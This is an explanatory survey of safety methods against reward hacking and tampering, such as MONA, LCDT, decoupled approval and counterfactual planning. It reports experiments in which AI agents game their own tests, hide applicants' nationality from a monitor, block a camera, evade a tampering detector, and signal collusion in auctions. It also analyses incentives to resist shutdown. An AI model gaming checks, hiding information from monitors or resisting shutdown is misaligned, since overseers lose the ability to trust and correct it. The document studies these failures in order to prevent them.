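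Since approval is on that list, the agent still gains from making the overseer think well of its present action, whether or not it does so honestly. Suppose it could rig the scales and, in the same step, convince the farmer that this would bring in a real harvest, so that she gave it an approval of 50. Rigging would then score 50 and planting 9. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that doing so can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent has no reason to influence the farmer today so that she will approve more readily next week.

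The theorem also depends on the rule about approval. If the farmer read the scales before scoring the action, the AI would again have an incentive to rig them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval is the discounted reward an expert would go on to earn, a MONA agent always earns at least as much as the expert. For example, suppose an expert farmer always eats her seed, but would harvest a crop if she found one. Reaching state B then has an approval of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the MONA agent plants the seed, while an agent that imitated her would eat it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval comes from the best possible policy, the MONA agent's policy is optimal too.

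But "reward" in these theorems means the reward the environment actually gives. In the new version of the seed problem, the best policy in state C is to record the false harvest. Approval based on that policy would be 90 for rigging, so the MONA agent would rig the scales. The optimality theorem shows that one-step training needn't make an agent incapable, but the approval that makes the agent optimal can also make it cheat.

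### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments where they expected ordinary training to go wrong. In each comparison, the MONA agent and the ordinarily trained agent received the same scores at every step, but only ordinary training gave earlier steps credit for later scores.

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem, and another model scored the tests for validity and correctness. Gemini then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup stands in for work such as research, where developers may lack an answer key and have to rely on the AI for part of the evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement in training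 by telling it that it was a bad programmer.

The researchers trained ten agents the ordinary way and ten with MONA. The ordinary agents scored well on the tests they wrote themselves but badly on held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked for a sorting program wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, such agents wrote programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the held-out ones, and a MONA agent given the same problem wrote a program that sorted the list.

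Filan asked why the MONA agents didn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct and a rater that judged only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that the researchers had told the rater to judge correctness, but that it probably also had some preference for thorough tests, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The researchers didn't try a rater that judged correctness alone. Both methods used the same rater, so its preference can't explain the difference between them. Lindner's answer does suggest that MONA works best if the overseer at least slightly prefers the honest step. If the overseer is indifferent, training doesn't push the agent either way, and the result depends on what the model already tends to do.

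In the loan experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. A monitor, another language model, penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers made up the applications so that cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it 100% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

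In five runs, ordinary training produced agents that scored higher than this while hardly ever triggering the monitor. They had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality covertly in the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores.

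The researchers also tested whether the ordinary agents' trick needed both steps by giving the rewritten applications to a decision-maker with no training on the task. Early on, the ordinary agents' texts swayed this decision-maker too, so the first step was enough. Later, the agents found a better version of the trick that relied on their learned ability to read their own hints.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so agents earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agents still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before they trained it. The result also suggests that the monitor, which supplied the approval, had little influence. Lindner explained that the MONA agents' texts were useful mainly because the applications were short and the agents could repeat everything that seemed relevant. The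 loan experiment is good evidence that cutting the credit between steps prevents this kind of hack, but it provides little evidence about whether approval can guide an agent through a long task.

The third experiment did test approval over longer tasks, but in a much simpler world. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The researchers want it to push in just one box. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, for almost twice the reward.

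The approval for each move was the value that an honest agent, which pushes in only one box, could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help an honest agent, so doing so earned no extra approval. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. The researchers then let the agent optimise over more and more steps, and at longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval. The larger the errors, the further ahead the agent had to optimise to do the task well. Hacking still began only at longer horizons, so errors narrowed the range of horizons that gave good behaviour without eliminating it. Lindner said he was surprised at how little the errors mattered, and mentioned a working range of around five to fifteen steps. But he considered random errors fairly harmless. He thought an overseer who consistently favoured the early steps of a hack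 would be more of a problem, and considered it an open question whether real overseers do.

In another test, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about the time it took to train a new network to behave properly. This suggests that MONA does more than make agents less likely to stumble on reward hacking, since this agent already used the hack when training began.

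A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more capable. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of reward hack. The first step of a long hack may happen to give a high reward by itself, and after taking it the agent may be close enough for the rest to fall within its horizon. They think agents are much less likely to find a hack by luck than by searching for it.

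In one environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes hiding signals in their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attributed this to problems with the training. The result is not evidence for or against MONA, because there was no lasting hack to prevent. Lindner also accepted that nobody would build a coding agent the way the researchers did, and said that realistic tests were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

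### When approval depends on outcomes

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried breaking their own rule by replacing the forecast with a trial run. A frozen model made the decision from the agent's rewritten application, and the resulting reward served as the agent's approval. This is related to decoupled approval, in which the overseer scores actions sampled separately from the ones the agent carries out. The agent still learned the hack, writing texts that led the frozen model to use the applicant's nationality, even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later self.

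Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Most also apply to the seed problem, assuming the people who rely on the scales don't object to the false reading.

| Source of approval | Approval of rigging | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer forecasts how she would carry on herself | 0 | plant |
| The farmer forecasts how useful the action will be to the agent | 0 | plant |
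| Traders bet on the harvest that the scales will record | 90 | rig |
| A hired hand finishes the season and reports the reading | 90 | rig |
| The agent finishes the season and reports the reading | 90 | rig |

They expect that in many cases the right choice will be the farmer's forecast of how useful the action will be to the agent, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. A betting market would fail because it would predict the reading more accurately. A trader may work out what the agent has done to the scales and bet on a reading of 100 without telling anyone why. Running the season in a simulator would also lead the agent to rig the scales, unless the simulator left out the possibility of tampering.

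Better forecasts can therefore make approval less safe, at least up to a point. Filan said that an overseer won't approve of the hack if they don't foresee the high reward, or if they see exactly how the agent would get it. But they might approve if they can tell that the reward will be high and not that the agent will get it illegitimately. Lindner agreed, but he found it hard to think of cases and thought this combination was unlikely when a person forecasts by imagining what will happen.

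Filan suggested a case in which an AI wants to hand part of its task to a company or another program. The overseer checks that the contractor has instructions to raise the right number and has good reason to think it will succeed, so she approves, although she can't foresee how it will do so. Lindner said that she is then approving of whatever leads to the measured outcome, which approval is supposed to avoid, and that he had no general way to prevent this. Delegation is an ordinary part of large projects, so the case is fairly realistic.

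### Showing raters what happens next

Forecasts can also be too weak. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of tuning chatbots on people's ratings, a rater who sees only the chatbot's reply may reward pleasant advice that turns out badly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulation of what the advice leads to before they judge it. The paper reports tests on three tasks in which an AI acts as a consultant, as well as experiments with people. The advice was significantly more useful than advice from chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

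Farquhar and colleagues recommend the opposite for very capable future systems. They note that flattery is a single-step reward hack, which MONA can't prevent, and that hindsight feedback gives agents a reason to attempt multi-step ones. They would rather keep to foresight and improve the raters' judgement in other ways, such as with AI assistance.

The better choice probably depends on how much the AI can do before the outcome arrives. A chatbot that answers one question about which product to buy has few chances to tamper with anything, and its raters benefit from seeing whether the customer was happy with the purchase, whereas an agent that runs a farm for a year has many chances to tamper. Hindsight simulation doesn't give the protection that MONA's rule is meant to give, even though its outcomes are simulated rather than observed, because an accurate simulation of the rigged scales would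 show the farmer a record harvest. Liang and colleagues also say that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptable simulations than theirs.

### Can a model learn to approve?

In practice, an overseer couldn't personally score every step of a long training run, so developers would have to train a model to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera gridworld. Heath, an independent researcher, began with the data DeepMind had released from the original experiment. In that data, ordinary training with a neural network ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm what DeepMind reported, but Heath didn't rerun the neural-network experiment to get them.

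Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple learned models. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour after a move, and the other predicted the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

The absence of hacking is limited evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that usually fails to do anything useful also fails to cheat. The best agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from a single run. More training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back. The result therefore doesn't show whether MONA would stay safe with a learned overseer good enough to be useful.

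### What one-step training costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to miss very good strategies that no overseer would foresee, and they give AlphaGo's 37th move as an example. Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure that it was one, because Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators seemed to understand it fairly well once they had seen it. Filan thought that some of the opening moves Go programs have since discovered were better examples. People may have to play out ten moves before they see why such a move works. But ten moves is not many in a game of about 200, so an overseer who could look that far ahead might approve of it.

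He proposed training a Go program by one-step optimisation against the judgement of a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and was optimistic that agents trained this way could surpass their judges, because people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. He often reads a student's research proposal that he would never have come up with and thinks that somebody should definitely do it. An AI that wrote proposals for the approval of many excellent researchers might therefore become much better at it than any of them. Leike and colleagues were less hopeful about agents that rely on users for action values. The theorem about experts guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the expert, so it doesn't settle whether the agent can do better.

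Developers also have to decide what counts as a step. If the agent in the seed problem could rig the scales and record the false harvest in a single step, its immediate reward would be 100. Even with an approval of 0 from the farmer, the total would be 100, so the MONA agent would do it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage. They admit that this might severely restrict an AI with strongly superhuman abilities, and that nobody knows how severely.

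Within those limits, longer steps are better because they give the agent more room to find good solutions. Lindner considers RLHF to be close to MONA already, since developers usually optimise each reply separately. For an agent doing research, he imagines letting it work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is promising, instead of judging the result after a day. Collecting such judgements would be expensive, but some experiments suggested that MONA agents need less data because they find good first steps more easily.

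Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring for it. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training unless developers can tolerate some hidden failures. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the training removes the bad behaviour the monitor can detect and what survives is harder to find. A MONA agent doesn't have the same reason to disguise an early step, because it isn't rewarded for what the disguise makes possible later.

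## Planning for the future while ignoring chosen effects

MONA doesn't credit an action with any of its later effects, and relies on an overseer to add the useful ones to the score. Other researchers have the agent forecast effects itself and plan over a long horizon, but they remove chosen effects from its calculation. For example, an agent could take account of how its action affects a harvest while ignoring how it affects the scales that weigh the harvest.

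Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Everitt and colleagues use to test for control incentives. Every variable is a node, and every node except the agent's current decision has a rule that gives its value, or the probability of each value, based on the nodes with arrows into it. Designers can remove a control incentive by deleting an arrow on the path that creates it and giving the node at the arrow's tip a substitute, such as a fixed probability. The agent works out the best action in the altered diagram and then takes it in the real world, where the effect represented by the deleted arrow still occurs.

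### An agent that thinks it influences nobody

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Adam Shimi and Hubinger cut the arrows that lead into other agents' decisions. (LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory".) An LCDT agent chooses as follows:

1. It draws a diagram of its situation and marks which nodes are decisions by agents. Its own later decisions count as another agent's.
2. It finds every path from its present decision to one of those nodes and deletes the last arrow on the path.
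3. It gives each of those decisions a fixed probability, based on a prior guess about what it will itself do now.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected utility in the diagram that remains.

Suppose a crop is worth 10 if somebody waters it. A gardener will water it with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if the agent asks her, and asking is free. The agent can also build an irrigation system, which costs 2 and guarantees water.

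| Option | Ordinary planner | LCDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the gardener | 9 | 5 |
| Build irrigation | 8 | 8 |

The ordinary planner asks the gardener, while the LCDT agent builds. If each could also frighten her with a lie that raised the probability of her complying to 0.99, the ordinary planner would lie, because the expected value would rise from 9 to 9.9. The LCDT agent would still value lying at 5. It has no motive to manipulate her, but it also has no motive to ask her politely. Shimi and Hubinger admit that such an agent can't even ask someone to open a door.

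The 5 in the table is calculated for an agent that expects beforehand not to ask. If it instead expects to ask with probability p, it predicts that the gardener will water the crop with probability 0.5 + 0.4p, whatever it actually does. When p is above 0.75, asking and doing nothing both look better than irrigation, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. It may then do nothing, in which case the gardener waters the crop only half the time.

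Shimi and Hubinger would mainly use LCDT agents to predict what HCH, the imaginary hierarchy of human advisers, would answer. An agent that only has to match an answer doesn't need to influence anybody. LCDT also removes a reason to match badly on purpose. In a simplified version of one of their test problems, an agent gets 1 point for matching a person's choice in each of two early rounds, where it can foresee the choices, and 10 points for matching it in a third. If the agent gets both early rounds wrong, the person will copy it in the third. Otherwise, the person will pick one of two options at random. Playing honestly earns an expected 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 points, while failing the early rounds on purpose earns 10. An LCDT agent assumes its early answers can't affect the person's last choice, so it plays honestly.

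Shimi and Hubinger considered weaker versions that cut the arrows only after a path has passed through a certain number of decisions. Even when that number is one, the agent deceives in the original version of this problem and rewrites itself if it can.

### The LCDT agent and the seed

Planting the seed puts a crop in the ground and leads the agent's later self to harvest it. LCDT counts the first effect but ignores the second, so the agent needs a fixed guess at the probability that its later self will harvest. Suppose the later self gets nothing if it doesn't harvest at once. Eating the seed now is worth 3, and the harvest is worth 9 after discounting at γ = 0.9. If the guess is 0.5, planting is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and the agent plants, but if the guess is 0.2, planting is worth only 1.8 and the agent eats the seed.

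How far ahead the agent plans therefore depends on the guess about its future behaviour. One reader of the post pointed out that an agent that expected to do nothing in future would never start a plan with several steps, and worried that it couldn't think a problem through either. An agent that expected to go on reasoning as it does now would again plan for the long term. Shimi and Hubinger don't say where the guess should come from.

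LCDT also doesn't prevent the agent from rigging the scales, because scales aren't agents. Rigging them doubles the registered harvest, so it is worth twice as much as planting honestly, whatever the guess. With a guess of 0.2, rigging is worth 3.6, so an agent that would rather eat the seed than plant it honestly would still plant it and rig the scales. If a person entered the rewards by hand, LCDT would exclude too many effects. The agent would expect the same reward whatever it did, so every action would look equally good.

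The agent can also change what other people's choices lead to. A commenter on the LCDT post gave the example of swapping the wires behind two buttons without trying to influence which one somebody presses. The LCDT agent on the farm might notice that the gardener turns on her radio with probability 0.95. If connecting the radio's switch to a sprinkler subtracted 0.5 from the plan's value, the plan would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, and the agent would prefer it to irrigation. Someone replied in the comments that the agent would have no reason to hide the wiring, so an overseer could find it. The agent would indeed have no reason to hide it, but the overseer could still overlook it.

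### Choosing which paths count

Designers may object to only some ways of influencing the gardener. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets them choose which of these effects the agent's planning ignores. It divides the state of the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage deliberately. A person's political views are an example, since few people would trust a company to write down which views its users should have.

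The objective scores an action a by the utility it would produce if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had after some default action ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The robust variables respond to the action a in the usual way. No path runs from a through Z to this score, so the agent has no control incentive over Z, however far ahead it plans.

Suppose the designers of the farm agent treat the mechanism of the scales as delicate, with "leave the scales alone" as the default. Rigging also plants the seed, so it produces a real crop, but the calculation now values that crop as if the scales had been left alone. Rigging is therefore worth 9, the same as planting, so the method removes the incentive to rig the scales without discouraging it. If tampering takes any effort, the agent plants honestly.

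The result depends on which variables the designers make delicate. If they made the reading delicate, planting would be worth nothing, because the calculation would ignore its effect on the reading too. If they made only the mechanism delicate, the agent could still soak the sacks. In the gardener example, they could make only her beliefs about the weather delicate, a distinction LCDT can't make. A false drought warning would then be worth 5 and an honest request would still be worth 9, so the agent would ask.

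Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed scores the short way at 0 and goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. The researchers think designers often want this flexibility. It also means the agent has no reason to pull the person out.

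To compute the score, designers must estimate how the delicate variables would have developed without the agent's influence. They can simulate a default policy they trust, use a rule for how the variables usually change, or hold the variables at their present values. If the estimate depends on the agent's action, even indirectly, the agent again has an incentive to influence the variables. Real-world experiments can supply the score only for effects within a single step, because nobody can run a world in which the agent acts but the gardener develops as though it hadn't. For effects over several steps, designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

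### Effects that nobody seeks

Removing a control incentive doesn't stop the agent from affecting the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting that path removes the intention in this sense, but the outcome may still happen.

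Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require a delicate variable to be stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it serious harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They can show that a variable is unstable by finding one ordinary way of behaving that damages it, but they have no general way of proving stability.

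Their own experiment used an unstable variable, users' tastes. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, recommender systems learned to predict what users would click on. Every ten steps, training replaced the least successful systems with copies of the most successful, which favoured systems that made their users more predictable. The researchers changed the score for choosing which systems to copy, calculating it as though users' tastes had developed without the recommender's influence. Across 100 runs, this slowed the drift in tastes without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

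The simulated users' tastes still drifted because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it showed each user the same topics more often. The result is only partly reassuring for a company worried about radicalising its users. If the article that interests a user most would also radicalise them, a recommender whose objective ignores their politics will still show it to them.

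### Asking about one action while taking another

In MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) addresses that incentive. Its agent also optimises one step at a time, and the overseer does the long-term planning when she judges actions. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses only her answer. An action carried out in the world is therefore not reinforced by a score it has influenced.

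Suppose the farmer gives planting an approval score of 9 and rigging the scales a score of 0, but rigging adds 20 to any score she enters during that step. Under ordinary approval training, rigging scores 20, so training favours it over planting. Now let the agent ask her to score one action while it takes another, and let p be the probability that it actually rigs the scales.

| Action the agent asks about | True approval | Average score if tampering adds 20 to every answer | Average score if tampering adds 30 to answers about rigging only |
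|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 9 | 9 + 20p | 9 |
| Rig | 0 | 20p | 30p |

In the third column, tampering raises both scores equally and planting stays 9 points ahead. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount whatever the question, it does not change the average training update. Policy-gradient training depends only on how actions' scores compare, so an equal addition to every score cancels out.

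The last column shows what happens without that assumption. Rigging overtakes planting when p is above 0.3, so an agent that rarely tampers would learn to stop, while one that tampers often would learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method may still prevent tampering if the agent's chance of choosing such an action is small enough at every step.

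The experiment used a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks recorded each score, so the agent could tamper with its score by pushing or throwing a block. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true reward per episode. The approval methods in the table are policy-gradient versions.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
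|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Discounted reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Discounted reward the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but it used them when it came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, leaving a rate of 6%, which matches that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The detector was a neural network that penalised tampering and ended the episode when it assigned tampering a fairly high probability. It had caught every case in a test on another agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time. That agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

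These results come from two runs per method, and the approvals came from a network that had already learned the task from incorruptible rewards. A person would find it harder to give approvals, because she would have to judge actions that the agent doesn't carry out. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that perfect decoupling is impossible, because she has to know something about an action to judge it, and whatever she learns changes her state of mind. The agent therefore still has an incentive to propose actions whose descriptions persuade her.

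### Planning in a different world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes cuts of this kind as constructing a second world. The agent learns about the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, and uses what it learns to build a planning world that differs from the real one in chosen ways. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real world.

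In Holtman's simplest example, the planning world ends after N steps, while the real agent goes on acting forever. A short horizon is therefore another way of ignoring chosen effects, where the designers choose to ignore everything after step N. Holtman sees some advantages in this, because the agent won't develop abilities that only become useful later, and people could exploit its short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

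His other designs keep the long horizon. In one, a stop button works in the real world but has no effect in the planning world. As before, suppose there is a 50% chance that an overseer will switch the farm agent off after it plants. In its planning world the agent always survives to harvest, so planting is worth 9 whether or not it jams the button, and it has no direct reason to jam it. But this also makes the agent overestimate its chance of reaching the harvest. If the overseer were 90% likely to switch it off, planting would be worth only 0.9, but the agent would still plant the seed instead of eating it for 3.

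Another design lets people correct the agent's reward function through a terminal while it runs. An ordinary planner that makes paperclips would maximise its reward by typing in a new function that gives it an enormous reward for nothing, and by removing anyone who got in its way. Holtman redirects the arrows so that the planning world scores all future events by the current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by typing in a new function, so it makes paperclips instead.

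Holtman calls the agent indifferent to a variable if designers could set it to any value in the planning world without changing the agent's expected utility. The agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal in this sense, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby. The stop button leaves a more serious indirect incentive. An agent might plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and the threats might work better if it first blocked their way to the button. He would also have the agent stop automatically if its expected utility rose above a set limit.

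### The cost of a false model

All these agents except the decoupled one plan with a model that is deliberately wrong. An LCDT agent may know that the gardener responds to requests, because the cuts apply only when it decides, not when it learns. Hubinger argued that such an agent would see no benefit in rewriting itself to correct the error, since it believes that its later decisions don't depend on what it does now. Holtman similarly argues that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and nothing in that world gives it a reason to remove the safeguards. Both arguments assume that the agent actually decides the way its designers specified.

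A false model can also lead to bad decisions. In the comments on the LCDT post, Joe Collman imagined an LCDT agent that could burn someone's kite. The agent has to assume that the owner's later choices don't depend on whether it does, so it expects him to go on steering a kite that no longer exists. Holtman commented that the calculation would still produce a score for burning the kite, but that the score might be garbage. In simulations of his own design, the people in the planning world ended up attacking the agent because their terminal didn't work, and this had confusing effects on what the agent did in the real world.

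Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence. Collman answered that such an agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it would expect its later self to carry on regardless. He added that it would accept any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that the agent would do these things in training, where people could see and correct them. He wanted an agent that misbehaves after deployment only if it also misbehaves in training.

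That defence is reasonable for an agent in a test environment, but designers still have to find an LCDT agent that behaves well. Collman doubted that they could, unless the agent simulated something trustworthy, which would move most of the problem into the simulation. He also argued that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that count as agents, and that the LCDT agent would then misjudge every adjustment whose effect ran through those parts. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. He hoped the agent might manage the simulation without creating agents inside it, which would be safer, but said this might be impossible to do efficiently.

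### Drawing the graph and training the agent

Someone also has to specify which parts of an LCDT agent's causal model count as agents. An LCDT agent that modelled a person as a mass of cells could deceive that person without breaking its rule. One commenter imagined it concluding that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found some useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets". Marking too many things as agents causes the opposite problem. If the farm agent counted a thermostat as an agent, it would assume that turning the dial could not warm the greenhouse.

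Shimi and Hubinger hope that language models already identify agents by default, because so much of their training text describes people making choices. Path-specific objectives require designers to separate a user's beliefs from everything around them, find a way to observe those beliefs, and decide which influences are wrong, a decision Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call ethically complicated. A short horizon requires none of this. Holtman thought short horizons and heavy discounting were about as useful, and about as imperfect, as LCDT against deception.

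It is even less clear how to make a neural network plan in this way. In the recommender experiment, the researchers could calculate the altered score because they had written the simulation and knew every causal arrow in it. A language model's representation of the world has no labelled arrows to delete. Rewarding the model for acting as though it ignored an effect might teach it to ignore the effect, or only to act that way during training. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* wrote that producing the right kind of reasoning by rewarding behaviour alone would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, and favoured methods that examine how the model reaches its decisions.

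Decoupled approval avoids much of this difficulty because it changes the training procedure and doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. Small changes to that procedure can still affect how much the agent tampers. When Uesato and colleagues left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, tampering in one version rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same.

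MONA's experiments with Gemini come close to testing path-cutting in a language model. They show that developers can cut a path in the training signal without drawing the model's own causal graph. But the researchers cut every path between steps, including useful ones, and had to rely on approval to make up for the loss of those useful paths.

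## Replacing the discounted sum, or the maximising

The methods described so far change how designers score an action. Designers can also keep the scores and change how the agent uses them, either by combining present and later rewards with a rule other than discounting, or by keeping the discounted sum but stopping the agent from maximising it. A new rule for combining rewards does almost nothing to reduce the incentives to jam switches and rig scales. An agent that doesn't maximise can be considerably safer, but it usually achieves less.

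### Dropping the discount

The usual alternative to discounted reward is average reward, which is what an agent earns per step over an endless run. Marklund and colleagues judge policies this way. They define a policy's average reward as the limit, as T grows without end, of

E[sum of the first T rewards] / T

The average reward over T steps, as T grows without limit, gives a reward a million steps away the same weight as the next one. But the rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect this average, because dividing by an ever larger T shrinks their contribution to zero.

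In the seed problem, the agent eats or harvests once and then earns nothing more, so eating, planting and rigging the scales all have an average reward of 0, and the average can't be used to choose between them. Suppose instead that the agent gets a new seed whenever it has eaten or harvested. Eating every seed then earns 3 per step. Planting and harvesting earns 10 every two steps, or 5 per step, and doing the same with rigged scales earns 10 per step, so the agent rigs the scales.

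Even on this endless farm, an honest agent that burned its first hundred harvests and then farmed perfectly would have the same average as one that never wasted anything. A stricter standard, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, distinguishes between the two. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. In the original seed problem without rigging, planting and then harvesting at once is best for every γ between 0.3 and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal. The standard also breaks the tie at γ = 1 that allowed an agent to tend its crop for ever, because harvesting at once is better for every γ below 1. Marklund and colleagues use a similar limit to define the relative value of a state. They subtract the best possible average from each reward, add up the discounted differences, and let γ approach 1. Burning a hundred harvests means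 200 steps at 5 points below the average, which lowers the sum by 1,000.

Blackwell optimality makes tampering more attractive because it is a good definition of caring about the long run. Suppose that tampering reduces the current reward by 1,000 and adds 1 to every later reward. At γ = 0.9 the later gains are worth only 9, so the agent doesn't tamper. Once γ is above about 0.999, the later gains outweigh the loss, so a Blackwell-optimal agent tampers, and so does one that maximises average reward. On the endless farm, either agent would also give up any finite number of harvests to prevent a permanent shutdown.

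A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises, supports the same conclusion. Suppose an agent meets a new situation after training, and its learned reward function makes shutting down the best choice there. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state that the agent never saw in training and can always return to gives a second function that fits the training equally well. If γ is high enough, shutting down is a mistake under this second function. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any function that fits, then the more such states there are, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

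Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may keep honouring them in new situations. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But it doesn't show that an undiscounted objective is any safer than a discounted one, since the theorem's conclusion holds only when the discounting is weak.

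### Combining objectives that discount differently

An agent may also serve several objectives, each with its own discount factor. A household robot might work for Alice, who is patient, and her husband Bob, who isn't. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that simply adding up such objectives can produce an agent that later acts against its own plans.

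His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play and has a separate objective for each. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the plan's values under the two objectives.

| Plan | Value as play | Value as work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
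| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays and puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

This agent is myopic in Demski's broad sense, but that doesn't make it any safer, because it has a reason to control its later self. If it could foresee its own procrastination, it would give up as much as 2.20 (3.20 minus 1.00) today to force itself to work from tomorrow.

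Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preference to meet some standard conditions of rational choice, to be indifferent between two options whenever every separate objective is, and to be consistent over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. If the separate objectives can have different discount factors, no combined reward that depends only on the present state and action can meet these requirements. Roughly, there are options between which the patient objective is indifferent but the impatient one isn't, so the combined objective must discount at the impatient rate. Swapping the two objectives shows that it must also discount at the patient rate, which is impossible if the rates differ.

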